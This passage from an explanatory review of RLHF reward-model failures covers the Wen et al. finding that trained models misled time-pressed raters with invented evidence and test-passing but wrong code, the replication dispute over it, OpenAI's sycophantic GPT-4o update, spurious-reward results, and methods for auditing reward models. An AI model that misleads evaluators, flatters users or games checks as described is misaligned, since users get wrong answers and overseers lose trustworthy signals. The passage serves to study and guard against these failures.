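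Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The raters didn't stop trying either. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters' written comments help explain what changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which helped raters spot the mistake. After training, its arguments were consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's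 program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, so the effect came mainly from the flawed rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. "Mislead" in the paper's title describes the effect on raters. The models need not have intended it, since training made high-scoring text more likely.

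A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than guessing on these models. The same detector had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

The raters were short of time, which is a different problem from lacking expertise. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of a QuALITY passage in three minutes. Other people had settled the correct answers by reading the whole passage with no time limit, so the task was within an ordinary reader's ability. Some of the programming problems, though, may have been too hard for the programmers at any speed. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' ability, which they list as a limitation, so we can't infer from their results how a layperson with a whole hour would do on the drug question.

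The raters in the table also hadn't supplied the training signal. The task-specific reward was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit, and the programming reward was a rule. So the study tests whether optimising an imitation of human judgement also fools real people. It doesn't compare training on hurried labels with training on careful ones.

### The passage that was missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code. The training scores followed the original pattern, with the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell somewhat. But a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

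The code had cut the passages short to fit a 482-token limit. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. A policy that got all the answerable questions right and guessed on the others would score about 57%, so training could raise accuracy very little.

The reward model scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without access to the passage. It could learn what convincing arguments look like, but it could not check whether an argument matched the passage.

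Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models. They also replaced the original language model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the new model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward rose with it.

To see which change mattered, the researchers kept the newer model and the new prompts but put the missing-passage faults back. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the model needed the passage to learn the task. But they had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the proxy reward rose, and that no longer happened. The older model or its prompts must therefore have contributed to the earlier fall, which undercuts the researchers' summary that the reward hacking was due entirely to the missing text.

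This test also doesn't settle the original worry. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and a model that stays near chance while its proxy reward rises could produce the same pattern. Only human raters could show whether its arguments had become more persuasive, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They reran only one of the three settings, on a computing budget that allowed one run at a time, and didn't retrain the programming model. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

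The original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes either, and that human judges in earlier research had also worked without the full story. They defended the shortened prompts as common in popular training software, but accepted that the largest companies could probably avoid them.

The reply is only half convincing. The raters had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model was in a worse position than the people it stood for. Shortening the policy's input doesn't imitate a rater. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had other aids for checking arguments. They also say the original paper didn't mention these choices about inputs, which is slightly too strong. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves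 the passage out of the policy's inputs, so most readers would take the list for shorthand. The main text presents the training as standard practice, which it wasn't for the reading task.

The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training still stands, but the sizes of the reading effects are weak evidence about RLHF in a pipeline that works properly. The programming result is more reliable, because its reward at least depended on running the program and its rule resembled what raters did. However, the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

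The dispute also shows that missing information can have the same effects as poor judgement. Suppose pharmacists label thousands of drug questions perfectly, but the software cuts off the patient's list of medicines from each prompt before the reward model receives it. The reward model then can't tell which drugs a blunt warning or a friendly reassurance concerns, so it may learn that pharmacists prefer whichever was right more often. A developer who sees approval rise without correctness should therefore check what information the raters, the reward model and the policy each had before blaming the raters.

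### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

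OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

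A small change in weights can have this effect. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user scores one point below a correcting answer on the primary signal and two points above it on the user signal. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the agreeing answer's advantage is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. Training then discourages agreement when w is below one third and encourages it when w is above one third. Several modest changes that are each harmless alone could together cross such a threshold.

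The episode is evidence about feedback from users, and OpenAI doesn't blame labels from paid raters. Users rate answers to their own questions without instructions, and often have a personal stake in being told they are right, whereas paid raters usually follow guidelines to compare two answers to someone else's question. A patient who gives a thumbs-up to the friendly advice about simvastatin may only have found it a relief to read. Paid raters can also favour agreement, but this episode doesn't show how much.

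The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But A/B tests at OpenAI measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. If users like flattery, adding their ratings to training will improve those results too. No test measured sycophancy directly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

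OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither statement gives results for a model trained without the thumbs signal. It is therefore unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than from the other changes.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can do better on an independent test after training even when the reward has not taught it anything. The experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks supply the reward, so no human raters were involved. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

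Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with five different rewards. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
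| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding correct answers raised the Qwen model's score by only 7.7 points more than giving rewards at random. But Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains from flawed rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Flawed rewards changed its score there by between -0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

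Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28% for the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved its score by 15 points without any training. More code can't explain the whole gain, because if every answer used code and was right 60.9% of the time, the gain would be 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards achieved.

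A random reward doesn't favour any habit on average, so something else must have strengthened this one. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits the proportion by which one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

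A competing explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable.

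They also found that the standard chat format, which wraps the question in conversation markers, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Part of the apparent gain came from the model learning to cope with that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or OLMo.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both accounts. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, though it does make the model's answers less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, so memorisation by Qwen-Math can't explain all the gains. They argue that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

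In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues compared two saved versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more specialised mixture of data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on synthetic problems. With answers written by the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The answers and rewards were the same within each comparison, so the difference in gains had to come from the model being trained. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but rarely uses.

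The averages are much smaller than the paper's most dramatic figures. The best single run took the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain with the same answers was only 4.5 points. A developer can identify that run only by testing all 16 against correct answers. The reward contained no information about correctness, but choosing the best run this way adds some, much as best-of-n sampling does with individual answers. Reporting only the best run would therefore make random training look far more useful than it is.

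*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the dispute is still open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so much of what researchers believe about this kind of training may not apply to other models.

A model trained on non-experts' labels could improve on a medical test even if the labels contained no medical information, because training brought out knowledge it already had or taught it the test's format. A developer using human ratings doesn't need to settle which explanation is right. One way to estimate what the raters contributed is to train the same starting model several times on randomised labels and compare the average results with those from the raters' labels. The difference is a much better estimate than the total gain.

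### Errors that a policy can find

Random rewards are harmless mainly because a policy can't learn to exploit randomness, so their harmlessness should only partly reassure anyone with careless raters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 collapsed when 30% were reversed.

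A predictable error had a far larger effect in another experiment they describe, by Egashira and colleagues. The checker for a set of arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with a working checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it brought too little reward compared with the alternatives.

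These results from trained models show the difference between random and shared rating errors. Raters who reward a confident opening regardless of what follows are more like the "Certainly" checker than the coin toss. Human biases are usually less reliable than these artificial triggers, and the half-reliable trigger suggests that a weak bias can be harmless when a model can get more reward by being right. On questions the model rarely gets right, it would presumably be more likely to exploit the same bias.

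### Few tests of expertise itself

The most direct test would be to have experts and laypeople label the same answer pairs, train a separate policy on each group's labels, and have other experts judge the policies' outputs blind. No such experiment seems to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from AI judges of different quality.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The weaker judges' errors were probably systematic, because random errors from a judge that is right 81% of the time should have slowed learning without reversing it.

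Another study used AI judges to score medical answers against rubrics. Measured against a panel of stronger models, the weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that an answer hadn't met. As training went on, the policy earned credit for criteria it had previously missed, and the undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A more capable judge applied the rubric more accurately, but it couldn't fix a rubric that rewarded the wrong things.

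A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. *EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, trained two reward models on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 (70.5% accurate) and one with labels from GPT-5 (75.5% accurate). The policy trained with GPT-4.1's labels scored slightly higher, at 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 scored the results and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did. The paper attributes this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores, which gave training a stronger signal. The differences are tiny, and spreading out the scores resembles weakening the KL penalty, so the comparison may partly measure how hard each policy was optimised. That is a good reason to match optimisation strength when comparing experts with laypeople.

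AI judges are an imperfect substitute for people. A weak AI judge may make different mistakes from a layperson, who can also look things up or admit to being lost. Research on human annotators of uneven skill exists for other kinds of training. *REALM* (2026), for example, tracks who supplied each label and accounts for differences in expertise during supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers. It doesn't use preference labels or a reward model.

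Some of the data for the missing experiment is already public. MultiPref has labels from both crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons, so a researcher could train a reward model on each group's labels without hiring annotators. The main expense would be paying other experts to judge the trained policies. Most of MultiPref's prompts are also ordinary ones on which lay raters do fairly well, so a small difference between the policies on those prompts wouldn't show that expertise matters little for questions about drug interactions.

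## Auditing a reward model before it is used for training

The surest way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and have people judge the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the gold standard, but it costs too much to repeat for every candidate. Cheaper checks can catch many faults first, and it makes sense to start with the least expensive. For example, if a simple check shows that the reward model never received the patient's list of medicines, there is no need to study its internals.

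### What the reward model receives

The easiest check is to read the reward model's input. A developer takes 100 random examples as they enter the reward model, after all formatting and shortening, and turns them back into text. Someone who knows the subject then decides whether the text is enough to judge the answers. This would have caught the missing passages in the reading experiment. Even if all 100 examples are complete, up to about 3% of the full set could be faulty, so a program should also count how many inputs hit the length limit.

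A reward model's scores may not depend on a fact even when the fact is in its input. To test for this, the developer changes the fact so that the other answer becomes the right one. Suppose answers A and B both say "the antibiotic" without naming it, and the developer replaces clarithromycin with amoxicillin in the prompt. Amoxicillin doesn't block the enzyme that clears simvastatin, so A's warning is now false and B's reassurance is correct, though B's advice about spacing the doses is pointless. If the gap between the two scores stays the same, the reward model isn't using the drug's name. If the gap shifts in B's favor, the model is using the name, but perhaps only because clarithromycin appears in more warnings.

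### Scoring it on the expert audit set

The next check uses the expert audit set. The reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the answer the experts chose. The developer should leave out pairs on which the experts disagreed, but report how many there were.

If accuracy is a and the set has n pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n). With 400 pairs and 70% accuracy, that is about 4.5 points. If the 400 pairs cover eight subjects with 50 pairs each, the margin for each subject is about 13 points, so a measured 70% on drug interactions is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 83%. Reducing the margin to 5 points in one subject takes about 320 pairs in that subject. Even if true accuracy is 70% in all eight subjects, there is roughly one chance in six that at least one will measure below 57%, so auditors should test more pairs in a subject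 before drawing conclusions from a single poor result.

Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones. Suppose one gets 280 of the 400 right and the other gets 296. If they differ on only 60 pairs, with the better model right on 38 of those and the other right on 22, the margin of error on the 4-point difference in accuracy is 3.8 points. It would be 6.2 points if each model scored a separate set of 400 pairs. A developer who tries many candidates on one audit set and keeps the best will overstate its accuracy, so part of the set should stay unused until the final choice.

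Breaking accuracy down by subject matters because a respectable average can hide a weakness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the one good answer out of four. The top model averaged 84%, but it scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers and 66% at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Frick and colleagues gave nine popular reward models pairs of answers from the same language model, one right and one wrong. The reward models picked the right answer 63% to 79% of the time on competition mathematics, but only 53% to 59% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, where guessing gives 50%. Newer reward models presumably do better, but they could have the same weakness in whichever subject is hardest.

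The audit should also break down results by difficulty and include some pairs in which neither answer is better. Malik and colleagues included questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training will push the policy towards one arbitrary right answer more strongly than away from wrong ones.

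Agreement between AI models is weak evidence that an answer key is correct in a specialist subject. Malik and colleagues relied on it for factual accuracy, keeping a label only if two language models agreed on it and spot-checking the results. This is reasonable for a public benchmark with hundreds of general questions. But in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters of the same material agreed 73% of the time. None of the models matched the human labels more than 74% of the time, and a smaller model trained for the task correlated with those labels better than any of them did. The human labels were noisy, so 74% may be close to the highest match possible. Still, the 89% agreement suggests that the two models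 relied on the same features of the text, and they could just as easily share a mistake about statins.

### The pairs where experts and raters disagree

A reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show where its mistakes came from. To find out, the developer also sends the audit pairs through the ordinary raters' queue and selects those where most raters chose the answer that the experts rejected. On each of these pairs, the reward model's preference must match either the raters' majority choice or the experts' choice.

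Suppose the raters agree with the experts on 280 of 400 pairs and disagree on 120. Two reward models each get 280 pairs right.

| | Copying model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Right where raters and experts agree (280 pairs) | 266 | 218 |
| Right where they disagree (120 pairs) | 14 | 62 |
| Accuracy against experts | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy against raters | 93% | 69% |

The copying model has learned the raters' judgement accurately, including their mistakes, so the developer needs labels from better-qualified people on the subjects where the 120 pairs cluster. The noisy model matches the experts on about half of the disputed pairs and makes many mistakes on the easy ones. It may just need more data or a stronger base model.

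The last row corresponds to the usual held-out accuracy, which gives a reward model credit for repeating its raters' shared mistakes. If s is the share of pairs the raters get right and d is the reward model's accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy against raters − accuracy against experts = (1 − s)(1 − 2d)

For the copying model, this is 0.3 × (1 − 2 × 0.117), or 23 points of undeserved credit. A larger held-out set would make the 93% figure more precise but would not reduce the 23 points. The raters' labels alone are not enough to calculate the correction, because both s and d depend on the experts' verdicts.

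Expert mistakes distort the reward model's overall score less than its score on the pairs where experts and raters disagree. If the experts are wrong on 3% of all pairs and the raters on 30%, independently, then the experts are wrong in about 7% of the disagreements. Another expert can help catch these mistakes with little extra work by reviewing the disputed pairs without knowing who chose which output.

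### Changing one thing at a time

Answers A and B differ in correctness, length, warmth and layout all at once. If the reward model prefers B, the developer can't tell which difference was responsible, or whether the reward model noticed that B was wrong. Matched pairs separate these. An expert writes a friendly, tidy version of the correct warning and a short, blunt version of the false reassurance, which makes four answers to the same question. Suppose they score as follows:

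| | Blunt and short | Friendly and tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00 (answer A) | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.40 | 0.85 (answer B) |

Within each column, the style is the same and the correct answer scores 0.40 higher. Within each row, correctness is the same and the friendly version scores 1.25 higher. So this reward model distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones here, and would predict that raters prefer the correct answer 60% of the time when the styles match. But style has about three times as much effect on the score, so B beats A by 0.85. If the correct and wrong answers in each column had scored the same, the scores would have shown no sensitivity to the pharmacology, and reducing the reward for friendliness would still have left A with the same score as an equally blunt wrong answer.

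A result from one question is weak evidence, so the developer repeats the test on many questions. If an inserted error lowers the score by 0.40 on average across 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.6, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.09 to 0.71. The developer can then conclude that inserted errors lower the score on average, but not precisely by how much.

Rewriting the answers is the hard part. Making an answer longer usually adds content, and a more confident tone can make a correctly hedged claim false, so an expert has to confirm that each restyled version is as correct as the original. Inserted errors should resemble the policy's actual mistakes, including omissions. Inserting an error may also make a sentence clumsy, and the reward model could be reacting to the clumsiness. A control version with a harmless edit of the same size in the same place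 shows how much of the drop in reward comes from the editing.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of test into a formal statistical procedure. It starts with pairs whose better answer is already known and computes the reward model's confidence in that answer, which is the sigmoid of the score gap. It then alters the pairs in a way that shouldn't change which answer is better, and the reward model scores them again. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To test whether chance could explain the average loss, the procedure randomly flips the signs of the losses many times. If the alteration had no effect, each pair would be as likely to gain confidence as to lose it, so the flipped versions show how large an average loss chance alone could produce. The procedure also corrects for running many tests at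 once, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems it reports.

Researchers applied ten alterations to 26 reward models, using pairs of answers from *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which answers differ in subtle errors and in style. Five alterations changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five changed the answers. On general chat, translating the answers caused a statistically significant drop in confidence for 22 of the 26 models, replacing words with synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the answers did so for only four. Confidence fell much less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

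Some of the lost confidence may have been justified. Zang and colleagues treat synonyms and translation as harmless changes, yet also describe them as altering the semantic core of an answer. In medicine, a near-synonym can easily refer to a different drug.

The larger limitation is that the test measures whether a reward model's judgments are stable, not whether they are correct. A reward model passes if it gives the correct warning a confidence of 0.1 both before and after an alteration, or if it gives every answer the same score. A developer worried about shared rating errors therefore can't use this procedure in place of the disagreement test, though the same statistics would work well on matched pairs written by experts.

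Zang and colleagues also checked whether the test predicts training results. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies on each, one with ordinary prompts and one with altered prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy from the altered setting did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881. That is a strong result for ten models, but testing only the extremes tends to inflate a correlation. Each comparison was also between policies trained on the same reward model, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would still have scored well.

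### Looking inside the reward model

The checks so far use only a reward model's scores. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine how it computes them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the reward model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone, whereas a single activation usually mixes many things.

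The study began with pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, then altered them until it ranked them wrongly. One method had GPT-4o reword the answers at the words the score was most sensitive to. Another added a line such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. The researchers recorded how the two answers in each pair differed on every feature, and trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from untouched ones.

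On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier using raw activations barely detected rewording, with 51% to 56% accuracy across four reward models. Using sparse features raised its accuracy to 92% to 95%, so the models' internals did contain clear evidence of the errors. Both methods detected the added phrases more easily.

Repairing the scores was harder. The researchers trained a correction that adjusts each score according to its features. It restored the right order in 81% to 100% of the harmlessness pairs with added phrases, but in only 20% to 65% of the reworded ones. For one reward model built on Llama 3.1, the classifier was 95% accurate on reworded pairs, but the correction fixed only about a fifth of them. The correction also caused mistakes on 2% to 15% of untouched pairs.

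I expect a developer would get more from the detector than from the correction, but both need pairs whose right order is already known. For the harmlessness data, the study treated the original human raters' choices as right. If those raters preferred answer B, the study's method would treat a reward model that switched to answer A as broken, and the correction would switch it back.

### Searching for bad answers that score well

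A developer can also search for a reward model's mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. They train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next words that raises the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This produces bad answers that score well, and the opposite procedure produces good answers that score badly. The search found more underrated good answers than random edits or prompts to a large language model did, but those simpler methods found overrated bad answers about as well.

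The search works only if training on reversed labels produces bad answers. On drug questions where most raters preferred the reassurance, reversing the labels would train the model to write correct warnings. The search would then report high-scoring warnings as faults.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor, a small classifier, uses the reward model's activations to estimate whether an answer got its score by exploiting the reward model. The Hacker is rewarded for fooling the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's latest exploits.

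The Auditor needs both honest and dishonest examples. The honest examples are answers that raters preferred and that also passed a task-specific quality check. The dishonest examples are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in a direction that is unusual for preferred answers.

The researchers then compared 500 honest answers with 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave them almost the same average, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor 0.89 and 0.21. When they multiplied the reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate during training, a Llama 3.1 policy gave in to a user's mistaken disagreement 36% of the time, compared with 68% after ordinary training and 34% before any. It cheated on 18% of coding tasks instead of 57%, and solved slightly more of them properly. (The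 multiplication requires positive scores, since shrinking a negative one would raise it.)

These results are strong for known kinds of cheating, but an Auditor trained on one kind didn't always recognise another. Training on sycophancy carried over fairly well to excessive length, but transfer to or from coding was only slightly better than chance. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need to be addressed in other ways. In the drug example, the direction from rejected to preferred would run from the correct warning to the false reassurance, so an even more reassuring answer would look normal. Checking the honest examples against an independent measure helps, but for medical advice that measure would have to come from experts.

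### Why benchmark scores predict training results imperfectly

Many developers simply choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. This would work if quality and error were independent and normally distributed, because accuracy on random pairs would then determine how much of a gain in score is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a different team from the one behind the reading experiment, calculated this relation numerically. It also has a short exact form. If a is the accuracy and k is the real share of the gain,

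k = sin²(π(a − ½))

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% is.

Real errors aren't independent of quality, and a few bad ones can matter a lot. In the earlier example, 1% of a model's answers are persuasive and wrong. Such answers appear in only 2% of random pairs, so a reward model that ranked every one of those pairs backwards would lose just 2 points of accuracy, too few for an audit set of 400 pairs to detect reliably. Yet best-of-256 sampling with that reward model would return one of these answers 92% of the time.

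Wen and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the performance of policies optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when optimised against that proxy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies optimised against equally accurate reward models could still perform very differently. On mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n and only about 0.15 for PPO. All the errors came from random flips, so the experiment doesn't cover the shared mistakes that held-out accuracy is worst at detecting.

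They also found that a test set with more answers per prompt predicts better, even when the total number of answers stays the same. But ranking several answers takes more comparisons, and once they accounted for the extra comparisons, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n and mostly disappeared for PPO. An expert audit set with two or three answers per prompt is therefore a sensible compromise.

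Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same Llama 3.1 model and trained a policy on each set with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then judged the policies, casting 12,190 votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model, although the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

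Their own benchmark did better, with a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the users' votes. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area it finds. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best predictors after comparing many metrics and categories. The votes also measured popularity rather than correctness. Accuracy at predicting crowd preferences forecast them better than accuracy at recognising correct answers did, as one would expect if voters often can't tell which answers are correct.

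In the largest test, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, and there the benchmark helped only to identify the weakest ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same model family as the policy. When they didn't, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

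Newer work mostly confirms that reward models with similar scores can differ greatly. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar results on standard benchmarks, each used to train the same Qwen policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed across general questions, science, code and instruction following.

Several teams have tried to better predict how well a reward model will work in training. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes weighting each one by the harm it would do in training. The weighted score usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the trained model's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's internal activations distinguish six dimensions of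 preference, and reports that scores on this test correlate strongly with training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that, for answers tailored to individual users, its scores predict both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

Gehrmann questions whether a general benchmark can be used to audit a reward model, because the model has to reflect one organisation's tasks and policies. In a small test, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, the metric was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. A developer who needed only one of those directions would have learned little from an average of the two. Similarly, a hospital choosing a reward model for drug questions would learn little from a general benchmark score.

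## Auditing the model during and after training

A reward model can pass every test before training and still give misleading scores during it, because the audit set contains answers like those the starting policy gives, and training moves the policy towards answers that used to be rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers supports its drug advice with an invented clinical trial. An audit set of 400 pairs would probably contain at most one such answer. If the reward model scores these answers highly, they could make up a third of the policy's output by the end of training. OpenAI's overoptimisation experiment used a gold model to detect this kind of decline in answer quality, but a developer with real users needs experts to detect it.

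### Measuring each checkpoint

During training, the developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Experts can't judge them all, so the developer needs a rule for choosing some. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) goes through the checkpoints in order, takes the next one whose reward is at least a fixed amount above the last one chosen, and always includes the one with the highest reward. This focuses the experts on the parts of training where the reward is rising. It works only if the developer saves checkpoints often, since experts can't later examine a large jump in reward that happened between two checkpoints.

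Every chosen checkpoint, including the starting model, answers the same held-out questions. The developer removes anything that identifies the checkpoint and shuffles the answers. One expert can judge all the answers to a question at once, because the expert only has to look up the drug interaction once. Ordinary raters should see each question only once, a rule Wen and colleagues also followed, because people may judge answers better the second time they see a question. Both groups say whether each answer is acceptable instead of choosing between two answers.

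The developer then plots expert-judged correctness, rater approval and proxy reward on one chart. Training reports often include a curve of reward-model scores on new prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, measured these scores every five steps. Such a curve shows whether the gain in score carries over to new prompts, but not whether the reward model scores the answers correctly.

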